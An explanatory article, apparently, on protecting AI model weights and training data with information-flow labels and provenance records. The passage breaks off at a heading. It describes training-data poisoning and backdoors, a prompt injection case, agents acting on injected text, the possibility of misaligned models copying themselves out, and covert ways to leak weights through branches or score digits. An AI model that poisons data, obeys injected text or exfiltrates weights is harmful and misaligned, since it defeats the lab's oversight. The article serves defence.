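# Information-flow and provenance tracking for protecting model weights and training data in AI labs

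## What AI labs protect, and why access lists are not enough

Information-flow tracking is a computer-security technique in which a system labels data, carries the labels along as programs copy and combine the data, and refuses any operation whose inputs have the wrong label. Provenance tracking records where a dataset, program or file came from and what people and programs did to it. Both are older than today's AI industry, but they are particularly useful to AI labs because a lab's most valuable possession is a set of files that many people and programs have to handle.

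Those files hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. The thief still needs the model's architecture, meaning its layout before training, but might work that out from the weights. RAND estimated that running the model would then cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also runs the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

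### One model, from raw text to customers

Building a language model starts with a corpus, the text and code it will learn from. Crawlers collect much of it from the public web, and the lab buys more from commercial aggregators. Engineers write filters to remove junk, contractors annotate examples, and scripts pack the result into training files. A huge number of strangers have contributed to the corpus, and nobody at the lab has read more than a small fraction of it.

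Next, a training program reads the corpus and adjusts the weights, using thousands of chips. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in training, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. Engineers start and repair the run, scheduling software assigns it to machines, and storage administrators manage the checkpoints. A frontier model's checkpoint can take up terabytes, and a late one is worth nearly as much to a thief as the final one.

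The lab then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on smaller, chosen datasets. Researchers load a checkpoint, train variants of it and hand those to evaluators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard with its own controls for the most sensitive systems, lists the work that needs direct access to weights: training, fine-tuning, inference (running the finished model) and mechanistic interpretability (studying what goes on inside a network). Finally, the lab serves the model. Its own staff use it, customers send requests over the internet to servers that hold the weights in memory, and sometimes another organisation runs a copy on its own machines.

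AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, open files and call other services, may be involved in any of these steps. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Agents make permissions harder to set in advance. The user states a goal and the agent picks the operations as it goes, so two routes to the same goal may access different files and services (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*).

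### Theft and corruption

A lab has two security aims for all this material, confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means nobody steals the weights or the private data, and integrity means nobody corrupts them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the integrity aim to the weights, the training data and the machines that train and run the model. An attacker who gains access to any of these might make the model worse or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase sets off.

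An attacker can most easily get in through the training corpus, because anyone can publish a web page. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, "Pliny the Liberator", who put malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). They think this suggests that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That is an extrapolation, since frontier models are far larger than those tested, but it is worrying because 250 bad pages are harder to find in a bigger corpus.

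Confidentiality and integrity constrain data in opposite directions. Confidentiality limits where data may go, and integrity limits what it may influence. A public web page is neither secret nor trustworthy. Finished weights are secret, and the lab relies on them. A dataset that a customer uploads for fine-tuning is secret but untrusted, so a single scale from "open" to "restricted" cannot describe it.

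### Who might do it

Outside attackers are the obvious adversary. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which provides AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the intruders reached billing records, access credentials and datasets. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same disclosure, reported that they also reached customers' incomplete model weights. Fireworks had at first detected no access to customers' models or datasets.

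Public cases of this kind are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The two findings are compatible if leaks are not counted as thefts, but weights leave the lab in both cases.

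Access lists do not stop insiders from misusing access they have been given. Google gave a software engineer, Linwei Ding, access to confidential information about its AI data centres, and the Department of Justice alleged that he spent a year uploading more than 500 files to a personal cloud account. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Prosecutors said he copied documents into Apple's Notes app and uploaded them as PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The files were documents, not model weights. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees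 warned about operational security lapses for years* adds that some staff had long complained about how widely information circulated inside the company.

Attackers can get in through cloud providers, contractors, software and other suppliers. The Fireworks intruders reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider that hosted the machines. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. RAND describes how an attacker slipped a malicious package into test versions of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, and extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Thiergart and colleagues class outside training data with outside hardware because both can arrive already compromised.

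An agent can also do harm because of text it reads. Prompt injection is text in untrusted data that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. RAND's early example is MathGPT, an application that used a language model to turn users' questions into program code and then ran the code. A user typed a prompt that produced code exposing the application's environment variables, where programs often keep their keys. The attacker in that case was the user, but an agent that reads web pages or shared documents can pick up such text from a stranger and act on it with the user's permissions. Thiergart and colleagues also count misaligned or compromised models, which might try to copy themselves out, as a distinct form of insider threat.

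### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranks defences by the attackers they should stop. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should withstand most standard operations by leading state-backed hacking groups. SL5 should withstand the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priority, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve it. The scale rests on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

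Security assessments in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below security level three (SL3), according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story that cites two unnamed sources. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. SL3 is the first level that covers insider threats, so a lab slightly below it cannot count on stopping attacks by its own staff.

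RAND's SL2 measures include keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on that. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which can be centralized this way, with research know-how, which is spread across code, chat messages and people's heads. But weights stay centralized only if nobody copies them outside the monitored systems.

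### What happens after the file is open

Access control decides who may open a file. Flow control governs where the contents go afterwards.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two checkpoints stored in a bucket, a cloud storage area with its own list of who may read and write to it. Thirty people may read this bucket. Her analysis tool does not run on the machines next to it, so she copies one checkpoint to a scratch bucket that the whole research division, a few contractors and several automated jobs can read. She plans to delete the copy on Friday.

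The storage service makes three checks that week:

1. May she read from the protected bucket? Yes.
2. May she write to the scratch bucket? Yes.
3. May a contractor read from the scratch bucket? Yes.

Each access check returns the correct answer, but a contractor whom the lab never cleared for weights can now download them. The access list was attached to the original bucket and did not carry over to the copy.

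RAND lists this among its ways to steal a model, under "additional (less secure) copies", and mentions both leftover training checkpoints and a researcher's forgotten temporary copy. The same thing has happened with other kinds of data. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment, where attackers found them. *Knowledge and Security* (2013) describes the long-standing general problem that access restrictions can control the release of information but cannot stop people or programs from passing it on afterwards, whether by mistake, out of malice or because some computation requires it.

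Under flow control, the checkpoint carries a label naming its thirty permitted readers. When the researcher tries to write it to the scratch bucket, the system compares that label with the bucket's access list and blocks the write, because the list includes contractors the label doesn't name. She can still read the checkpoint, and can still put her charts in the bucket if the lab has cleared them for the bucket's readers.

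The lab could tighten its access lists by barring anyone who reads the protected bucket from writing anywhere less protected. This crude flow rule would stop someone from copying the weights out, but it would also stop them from sending an email or saving a chart, because it applies to the person regardless of what they are sending. The lab could also let fewer people read the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted the number down in the low tens, though others called that unnecessary or unworkable. But somebody has to have access, and the list doesn't control what that person does with the weights after reading them.

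Access checks also fall short for agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to a server. An access check can only grant or deny the agent the key. It should grant it here, but the lab also needs to ensure that the key goes only to that server. Zhou and Zhang likewise separate permission to read a document from permission to send it.

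### Labels, sources and sinks

A label is a mark attached to data to show how secret it is, how far it can be trusted, or both. Confidentiality labels specify who may learn the data, and integrity labels specify whether it may influence important operations. Data gets its label at a source, such as the program that writes checkpoints or the crawler that brings in web pages. The system checks the label at a sink, such as a write to a storage bucket or a message to an outside address. When a program combines data with different labels along the way, a rule called the join determines the label of the result.

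*Static Information Flow Control Made Simpler* (2022) gives the example of a program with a network connection and a database. Confidential data must never flow to the network, and data from the network must never flow to the part of the program that controls the database. The network is therefore a sink under the confidentiality rule and a source under the integrity rule. The rules also cover indirect flows, so a value that depends on network data through several intermediate steps is still barred from the part that controls the database.

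A privileged operation is an action that can read, change or release protected assets, such as loading a checkpoint, adding a dataset to a training run or editing an access list. These operations are natural places to put a sink, but a lab also needs sinks at some operations that take no special privilege, such as posting to a chat channel, because they can also leak a key.

### Blocking an action and recording a history

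Taint is a label on data from a restricted source, and the system copies it to anything that programs compute from that data. Taint tracking works while the program runs, so the system can check the label before a write and stop a checkpoint from reaching a scratch bucket. The label can be a single bit meaning "came from the open web", which is enough to block an action but not to identify the web page, the date, or the filter that let the page through.

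Provenance records hold that detail. Suppose the lab learns in March that a code repository it crawled the previous summer contained a backdoor. A taint bit doesn't help, because practically the whole corpus came from the open web. The lab needs a record linking that repository to particular training files, those files to particular runs, and the runs to checkpoints and the models it is now serving. Banerjee and Aarne ask for auditable records of this kind, covering what data a lab used and where it came from. For the researcher's forgotten copy, a provenance record would show who made it, when, and from which original, but it would not have stopped her from making it.

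A lab can also check the history of data or weights before using them. ToolFence, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, checks where the sensitive values in an agent's tool call came from before the call goes through. It might accept an address from the company directory but reject the same address from a stranger's web page. Zhou and Zhang add that a trustworthy origin is evidence but does not by itself grant authority. Finding the right recipient for a report in the directory does not authorize an agent to send that person anything more. For weights, a lab could use a loading program that rejects any checkpoint whose record does not lead back to an approved training run.

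## How labels spread through a computation

A label on a checkpoint is of little use if a program can read the checkpoint and write an unlabelled copy. Programs also combine data, so a tracking system needs a rule for labelling whatever they compute. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, supplied the rule that tracking systems still use. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built the same lattice structure into a Microsoft system for AI agents.

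### The order, the join and the flow rule

Denning's model has a finite set of labels and an order on them, where A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. In this model, data flows from one place to another whenever the value in the first affects the value in the second. Copying a number and adding it to another number both count as flows.

Denning argues for each property of the order by showing what would go wrong without it:

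- A ⊑ A. Otherwise a program could not even leave data where it is.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C. Otherwise a program could make a forbidden move in two permitted steps.
- If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ A, then A and B are the same label. Two labels that permit exactly the same flows are one label too many.

There is also a lowest label, for data that may flow anywhere. Constants such as the number 7 normally have it.

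The join of two labels, written A ⊔ B, is the label for anything a program computes from data labelled A and data labelled B. It has to be at least as restrictive as each of them, so A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B. Otherwise a program could strip the label from a secret number by adding a public zero to it. The join should also be no more restrictive than necessary. If data labelled A and data labelled B may each go to a place labelled C, then data computed from both may go there too. In symbols, if A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C. An order with these joins, and a matching operation in the other direction, is called a lattice.

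The flow rule follows. When a program computes a value from inputs x₁ to xₙ and stores it in y, the system requires

label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ) ⊑ label(y).

If y has a fixed label, as a public storage bucket does, the system refuses any write that fails this condition. If y is a temporary variable whose label may change, the system can set label(y) to the join, which makes the condition true. Because the order lets permitted steps chain together, a sequence of operations is safe if each one is. The system therefore needs only the current labels, not a file's whole history.

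Labels that list permitted readers work the same way. Data with such a label may flow only to places where every reader is on the list, and the join of two labels is the set of people on both lists. Suppose a lab fine-tunes the checkpoint from the earlier example, which thirty people may read, on a customer's dataset that twelve people may read. If nine people are on both lists, only those nine may read the resulting model.

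### Public below secret, trusted below untrusted

The smallest useful confidentiality order has two labels, with public ⊑ secret. Public data may flow into a secret file, but secret data may not flow into a public one. The join of secret with anything is secret.

The smallest integrity order also has two labels, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. The order ranks labels by how tightly they restrict data, not by how valuable the data is, so untrusted goes at the top, even though most people would put trusted there, next to secret. Trusted data needs no integrity restriction. A lab can safely copy a reviewed configuration file into a folder of untrusted files, but it can't safely copy untrusted data into the configuration file. Because untrusted is at the top, its join with any label is untrusted.

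A full label has two parts, one for secrecy and one for trust, and the system compares and joins them separately. With two levels in each part, there are four labels. Data labelled (public, trusted) may flow anywhere, while data labelled (secret, untrusted) may flow only to places with that same label. Larger sets of labels are common, though organisations use few of the combinations. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* describes a military scheme with four secrecy levels and eight project categories. The scheme uses 21 of the 1,024 possible labels.

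### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

Security researchers had written rules of this sort before Denning, but as restrictions on what a running program may read and write. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the best-known model, for the MITRE Corporation. In Sandhu's formulation it gives each running program a label and imposes two rules:

- A program may read a file only if label(file) ⊑ label(program).
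- A program may write to a file only if label(program) ⊑ label(file).

People usually remember these as "no read up" and "no write down". A program that reads file A and writes file B must satisfy A ⊑ program ⊑ B. This implies A ⊑ B, which is Denning's flow rule. The system can enforce this without inspecting what the program does between the read and the write.

Sandhu illustrates this with three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but does not want Harry to see it. Dick is honest, but he opens the file in a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor quietly makes a copy that Harry may read. An access list doesn't prevent this, because Dick's programs have Dick's permissions. Under Bell-LaPadula, the editor has to run as a secret program to open a secret file, so its copy is secret too, and Harry can't read it without a secret clearance. If Harry has one, the two-label version doesn't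 stop him. A lab in which hundreds of people are cleared for "secret" would need narrower labels, such as lists of named readers.

The write rule applies to programs, not to the people who run them. Someone who knows secrets may log in at the public level and write a public document from memory, and the model relies on them to leave the secrets out.

Bell-LaPadula also lets a public program write to a secret file, since that flow goes upward. A program with no clearance could overwrite a checkpoint with garbage. Biba's model prevents this by applying the same idea to integrity. In its usual wording, a program may read only data at least as trusted as itself and write only to places no more trusted than itself. If the most trusted level is put at the bottom of the order, these become the same two rules as above, and Sandhu concludes that the models do not fundamentally differ.

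Combining the secrecy and trustworthiness rules requires two separate labels. If a lab used a single scale for both, the opposing rules would let each program use only files at exactly its own level.

### A checkpoint and a web page

Suppose a researcher tests a model on quiz questions that somebody posted online. Her script writes a report with the scores and suggested settings for the next training run.

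```
1  w = read("checkpoint_0412")
2  q = read("quiz_from_web.txt")
3  r = evaluate(w, q)
4  publish(r)
5  start_training(r)
```

Line 1 reads the checkpoint, which the lab keeps secret and relies on, so w has the label (secret, trusted).

Line 2 reads the web file. Anyone can see it and anyone might have written it, so q has the label (public, untrusted).

Line 3 uses both inputs. The join of secret and public is secret, and the join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted, so r has the label (secret, untrusted), which neither input had.

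Line 4 tries to put the report on a public web page. The page is a sink with the label (public, untrusted), because anyone can read it and nothing important depends on it. Secret ⊑ public is false, so the system blocks the write.

Line 5 tries to start a training run with the report's suggested settings. This privileged operation runs on the lab's protected machines, so it may use secret data, but untrusted data must not influence it. The sink's label is therefore (secret, trusted). Untrusted ⊑ trusted is false, so the system blocks this operation too. Otherwise, whoever wrote the quiz could influence how the lab trains its next model.

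| Label of the data | May the script publish it? | May it configure a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| public, trusted | Yes | Yes |
| secret, trusted | No | Yes |
| public, untrusted | Yes | No |
| secret, untrusted | No | No |

Each input could go to one of the two sinks. The report can go to neither, but it can still go into an internal results folder with the same label.

### Information that moves without a copy

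The flows so far have all been explicit, meaning that a program takes some data, computes with it and stores the result. A program can also pass on information through which lines it runs. Let k be one secret bit of the checkpoint, and let x and y be variables that anyone may read.

```
1  x = k
2  y = 0
3  if k == 1: y = 1
```

Line 1 is an explicit flow from k to x. Lines 2 and 3 create an implicit flow from k to y. They store only the public constants 0 and 1, but y always ends up equal to k. This flow happens even when k is 0 and line 3 stores nothing, because a reader who finds y still at 0 knows that k was not 1.

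A malicious program could write out the entire checkpoint by repeating lines 2 and 3 for every bit, and a tracker that follows only copies and arithmetic would label the output public. Ordinary programs also leak this way, but usually in small amounts. For example, an error message that appears only for models above a certain size reveals whether the model is above that size, but not its weights.

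In the 1970s, J. S. Fenton proposed a remedy using an abstract computer called the Data Mark Machine. The machine keeps a label for the program's current position, now usually called the program-counter label. When the program reaches a test on secret data, the machine joins that data's label into the program-counter label, then restores the previous label when the program leaves the branch. Inside the branch, the program can store a value only in a destination that can accept both the value's label and the program-counter label. Storing the public constant 1 in y on line 3 above therefore counts as a secret write.

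### Noninterference

The flow rule describes what a system should check. Noninterference describes what the checks should achieve. Let P be a program, and let P_pub(s, p) be everything that a public observer sees when P runs on secret input s and public input p. P has noninterference for confidentiality if

P_pub(s, p) = P_pub(s′, p) for all s, s′ and p.

In words, changing the secret input never changes anything the public observer sees. The integrity form swaps the roles. Let P_tr(t, u) be the trusted outputs when P runs on trusted input t and untrusted input u. Then P has noninterference for integrity if

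P_tr(t, u) = P_tr(t, u′) for all t, u and u′.

So an attacker who controls all the untrusted input can't alter a trusted output. The three-line program fails the confidentiality test for both x and y, since each differs between k = 0 and k = 1.

Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) use this version, which compares a program's results on two inputs, in their survey of the field, *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*. The original definition, from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), concerns users who give commands to a shared machine. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for any sequence of commands, deleting all of G's commands would not change the output that any user in H gets after the sequence.

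Whether a program meets the definition depends on what the observer can see. If the observer can measure running time, a program fails when a secret determines whether it takes one second or ten to print the same public answer. The flow rule does not prevent leaks through such covert channels, and Denning left them out of her model.

The integrity form of noninterference also guarantees less than its name suggests. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a system can damage its own data by computing it incorrectly. For example, a buggy filter could ruin a training corpus without outside influence, and noninterference would still hold.

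The confidentiality form of noninterference is too strong for a lab to apply everywhere. A model's answers depend on its weights, so a server must violate noninterference between the weights and the public to give customers useful answers. The lab can still require noninterference from its storage, scheduling and logging software, but it needs a deliberate exception at the point where answers leave the server.

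### Why watching one run is not enough

Noninterference compares two runs of a program, but a run-time tracker has data from only one. Fenton found a short program that exploits this limitation. In that program, the variable a is secret, while b and c start out public. The tracker has a program-counter label and raises a variable's label whenever the program stores a restricted value in that variable.

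```
1  b = False; c = False
2  if not a: c = True
3  if not c: b = True
```

| | a is True | a is False |
|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | c is False and public | c is True and secret |
| After line 3 | b is True and public | b is False and public |

In both columns, b ends up equal to a but is still labeled public. When a is True, line 2 stores nothing, so the tracker doesn't raise c's label and treats line 3 as a test on public data. When a is False, the tracker raises c's label, but line 3 stores nothing, so b's label never changes.

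Fenton's own machine avoids the problem by fixing every label in advance. If c is permanently public, the machine skips the assignment on line 2 and continues. Then c is False and b becomes True in both cases, so the secret is safe. Fenton proved that with fixed labels it is enough to check the assignments that run. However, the program now gives the wrong answer whenever a is False.

The system could stop the program instead of skipping the line, but then anyone who can tell whether the program finished learns something about a. Run-time systems that track branches carefully often accept this leak. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (Vassena, Russo and colleagues, 2022) proves noninterference for two such systems, assuming that nobody learns anything from whether a program terminates.

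Enforcement can leak information in other ways. Denning describes a program that holds a secret number x and commits x security violations, so that its owner can learn x by counting the blocked operations in the log. An administrator could stop logging violations, but that would make debugging hard. Label changes can also leak information. If a program decides whether to raise a file's label based on a secret bit, and raising the label hides the file from public users, they can learn the bit by checking whether the file is still there.

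Many practical trackers ignore branches and follow only copies and computations. According to Costa and colleagues, this kind of tracking can guarantee explicit secrecy and enforce rules about which actions a system may take. Explicit secrecy means, roughly, that restricted data doesn't leak through the values a run copies and computes, though an observer could still infer something from the branches the run took. They consider this combination enough to stop most practical prompt injections. It offers weaker protection against someone who can write the program, because they can get around it with three lines of code.

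### Checking a program before it runs

A static checker analyses a program's text before it runs, so it can examine branches that a particular run would skip. In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning designed a check simple enough to fit into most compilers of the time. It could prove that supposedly nonconfidential results did not depend on confidential inputs.

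Such a checker needs little more than the flow rule and a program-counter label, written pc here:

- An assignment y = e passes if label(e) ⊔ pc ⊑ label(y).
- For a test on c, the checker examines both branches with pc raised to pc ⊔ label(c), then returns pc to its old value.

Fenton's program now fails, because no choice of labels lets b be public. If the programmer declares c public, line 2 breaks the assignment rule, because it stores a value in a public variable inside a test on a secret. If she declares c secret, line 2 passes, but line 3 becomes a test on a secret, so b has to be secret as well.

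The static checker can safely lower pc after the test, though the run-time tracker couldn't. The checker has confirmed that neither branch stores anything in a public variable, and the program reaches the next line whichever branch it takes. Sabelfeld and Myers say this is how static checking can be more precise as well as safer. To be as safe, a run-time system may have to treat everything after the test as secret.

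Static checking also prevents the leak through the violation log, because a program that passes the check never attempts a forbidden write. It adds little or no running time.

But the programmer has to declare labels for the variables, and the checker rejects some harmless programs. For example, it rejects a program that sets the public variable y to k and then immediately overwrites it with 0, even though the final y reveals nothing. The checker also relies on the compiler and the hardware. Denning's example is a language that doesn't check array bounds, which lets a program reach memory that its source code doesn't refer to.

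Some labels don't exist until the program runs. A script that opens whichever file the user names might get a public file today and a secret one tomorrow. Practical designs therefore combine the two methods, as the title *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control* (Myers, 1999) suggests. For a lab, static checking looks most realistic for small programs that rarely change, such as the service that loads checkpoints. It looks less realistic for research code, which changes daily and calls large libraries that nobody has labelled, and for AI agents, which may write a command seconds before running it.

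### One label for a variable, a process, a file or a machine

Designers of a tracking system also have to choose how much data shares one label. Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, distinguishes fine-grained systems, which label individual values and variables, from coarse-grained ones, which label a whole container of code and data, such as a process (a running program with its own memory).

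Suppose a script reads a secret checkpoint, saves a score, and then posts a maintenance notice that it read from a public file. The notice does not depend on the checkpoint.

| What shares one label | Example | What happens to the notice |
|---|---|---|
| A variable or value | Perl's taint mode, Jif | It stays public, and the script can post it |
| A process | HiStar, Flume | The script can't post it after reading the checkpoint |
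| A file | ADEPT-50 | It becomes secret if the script adds it to a log that also holds the score |
| A machine | An isolated cluster | No program on the machine can post it |

Perl has had a taint mode since around 1990. It taints values that come from outside the program, such as text from a web form, and stops the program with an error if a tainted value reaches a dangerous operation, such as a system command. Taint mode tracks only integrity, with one bit per value and no program-counter label, so if a program tests a tainted value and stores one of two constants depending on the result, the stored constant is untainted. This is reasonable because taint mode is meant to catch honest programmers' mistakes.

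Jif, a compiler for an extended version of Java, tracks variables mainly by static checking. It uses the decentralised labels that Myers developed with Barbara Liskov at MIT. A decentralised label holds several policies, each with an owner and that owner's list of permitted readers, whereas most label schemes assume one authority decides what is secret. In the earlier fine-tuning example, the model would keep both the lab's list of thirty people and the customer's list of twelve. The same nine people could read it, but the customer could later add readers to its own list without being able to change the lab's. This suits data that belongs to two organisations that don't fully trust each other.

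In HiStar, a research operating system from 2006, the kernel (the core of the operating system) labels each thread (one line of execution within a process) and the objects that threads read and write. A thread must raise its own label before reading secret data, and the kernel then blocks it from writing to public places. This covers implicit flows inside the program, because everything the thread writes has the thread's label whichever branch it took. It also works for programs in any language, without their source code. This is a big advantage over labelling every variable for a lab whose training jobs mix Python scripts with compiled graphics-chip libraries.

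A system that labels files also needs a rule for the programs that carry data between them, and the rule has to cover writing as well as reading. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system of the 1960s, gave each process the join of the labels of all the files it had opened. But as Denning read its published description, it also let a process with top-secret clearance write to an existing file with a lower label, so top-secret data could end up in that file.

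Labelling a whole machine is the crudest method and the easiest to check. The lab treats everything on the machine as secret and controls the few places where data can leave. It doesn't have to trust the software on the machine to track labels correctly, but it must decide whether to release each item, even a maintenance notice.

### Over-tainting

Labels built from joins can only become more restrictive. In a long computation, restrictive labels tend to spread until the system blocks most of the useful things a program could do. This is over-tainting. Sabelfeld and Myers call it label creep and judge that it makes purely run-time labelling too restrictive for general use.

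Coarse tracking spreads labels further because unrelated data shares a label. Suppose a scheduling program runs for months, assigning training jobs to machines, and on Monday it reads a job description that somebody copied from a web page. With variable-level tracking, that job description is untrusted and the other jobs are unaffected. With process-level tracking, the scheduler becomes untrusted, as does every assignment it writes afterwards and every program that reads those assignments. By Friday the system might refuse to start any privileged job, even though nobody has attacked it.

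Biba considered a rule under which a program's integrity falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. He disliked it because a program could lose the ability to write its own files just by reading the wrong input, and would have to be restarted to recover. In a variant where files also lose integrity, careless programs would eventually reduce everything in the system to the lowest level. Biba's strict rule blocks the read instead, so a job scheduler would keep its trusted label but could not open an untrusted job description.

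Programmers can limit the spread by dividing a program into parts. The scheduler could hand each job description to a short-lived helper process, which becomes untrusted and then exits. The scheduler would pass on the helper's output without opening it. Vassena and colleagues describe such mechanisms in several coarse-grained systems. HiStar, for example, has gates, which let a thread call code in a separate compartment. LIO, a library for the programming language Haskell, has a block that confines the taint. Code inside the block may read secrets, and the block's result gets a secret label, but the program then continues with the label it had before the block.

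Vassena and colleagues proved that coarse tracking can be as precise as fine tracking, although researchers had believed for decades that it was inherently less precise. Their proof covers two small programming languages, one of each kind. They gave a translation in each direction that preserves what a program does, and a computer checked the proofs. The coarse language needs some way to confine taint, as LIO's block does. So a process-level system can in principle be as precise as a variable-level one if somebody divides the program finely enough. Their translation does this automatically, though they call its way of dividing programs naive. The coarse languages were easier to prove secure, and the proofs for the fine-grained ones were 43% to 74% longer.

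Even perfect variable-level tracking over-taints, because a label records where a value came from, not how much it reveals. If k is secret, a tracker that applies the join will label k − k secret too, although it is always zero. An evaluation script might read terabytes of weights and output only the word "passed". That word gets the same label as the weights, so the lab can publish it only if an authorized person or program lowers its label.

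## When a label may be changed

If a lab enforced the flow rule without exceptions, customers could not read its models' replies, because every reply depends on secret weights. If it also loaded only trusted checkpoints, it could not use its own models, because most training text comes from the open web and the join makes any model trained on that text untrusted.

Labs therefore need ways to change labels on purpose. Declassification lowers a confidentiality label so that the lab may release the data. Endorsement raises an integrity label so that the lab may rely on the data. Both move data down the lattice, from secret to public or from untrusted to trusted. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) calls both downgrading.

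Both operations change only the data's label, so security depends entirely on who relabels the data and on what grounds. Noninterference provides no criteria for this, because it forbids declassification altogether. In *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) call noninterference the *E. coli* of information-flow security, "highly studied but too simple".

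### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the rules that researchers have proposed for releases by four questions:

- What does the release reveal? A company might publish the average salary but not the individual salaries.
- Who controls it? In Jif, the Java extension described earlier, code can relax only the policies of the owner it acts for.
- Where does it happen? Secret data might be allowed to flow to one release program, and from there to the public, but never directly. This deliberately breaks Denning's rule that permitted steps chain together.
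- When does it happen? A shop might release a software key only after the customer has paid.

A rule that addresses only one of these questions can fail badly. Suppose a rule lets a shop log at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. The rule limits what the shop reveals but not who picks the digits, so an attacker who picks them can collect all sixteen over four purchases.

The "what" can be made exact by weakening noninterference. Let e(s) be the fact about the secret s that the lab is willing to release. The program may reveal e(s) and nothing more if

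P_pub(s, p) = P_pub(s′, p) whenever e(s) = e(s′).

If e(s) gives the parity of s, the public may learn whether s is odd or even, but nothing else about s. If e(s) is a constant, the condition reduces to ordinary noninterference.

### Releases that an attacker can steer

Robust declassification deals with "who". Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, require that an attacker control neither what a program releases nor whether it releases anything. Take a program in which z is secret and y is public:

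```
if x: y = declassify(z)
```

Suppose a program uses x to decide whether to declassify z. An attacker can control whether z is released by setting x, or control what is released by getting another secret copied into z. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can influence neither x nor z. In practice, a checker allows a declassification only if the data is trusted and no untrusted data affected whether the program reached that point.

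An attacker who interferes should learn no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers give the example p = u × s, where s is secret, p is public and the untrusted variable u starts at 0. An attacker who only watches p sees 0, but one who can change u can set it to 1 and read s from p.

Requiring every attack to reveal the same amount would be too strict a test, because some attacks reveal less than watching does. Kanniwadi and Myers describe a program that prints u₁ if s is true and 1 − u₂ if it is false, with both untrusted variables starting at 0. An attacker who only watches the output learns s, while one who sets u₁ to 1 sees a 1 either way and learns nothing. Interfering gives the attacker no advantage here. Kanniwadi and Myers's definition therefore requires only that, for every attacker who interferes, some attacker who only watches could achieve the same result.

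### Publishing a benchmark score

The evaluation script in the previous section produced a report labelled (secret, untrusted), because it combined a checkpoint with a quiz from the web. To publish the score, the lab has to declassify it. The declassification is robust only if somebody first checks the quiz, endorses it and freezes the approved version. Otherwise, the quiz's author would influence what the lab releases.

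A percentage score rounded to one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most 10 bits. An unrounded 64-bit number can carry more, and whoever wrote the evaluation script could hide part of the weights in its last digits. The release should therefore go through a small program that reads one number, rounds it and posts it. An evaluation lead who did not write the script could authorise the release, based on a record of which checkpoint, questions and code produced the number. She might also wait until the lab has announced the model, since a surprisingly high score can itself be sensitive information.

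The number might still encode a secret instead of a score. Suppose the script overwrites the model's graded answers with bits of a private key before it takes the average. The release program still receives an ordinary percentage. This violates the formal condition, because two systems with equally good models but different keys would publish different numbers. A reviewer who looks only at the line containing "declassify" would miss the leak. Sabelfeld and Sands warn about this kind of laundering, in which other secrets affect an expression before the program releases it.

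### Answering a customer

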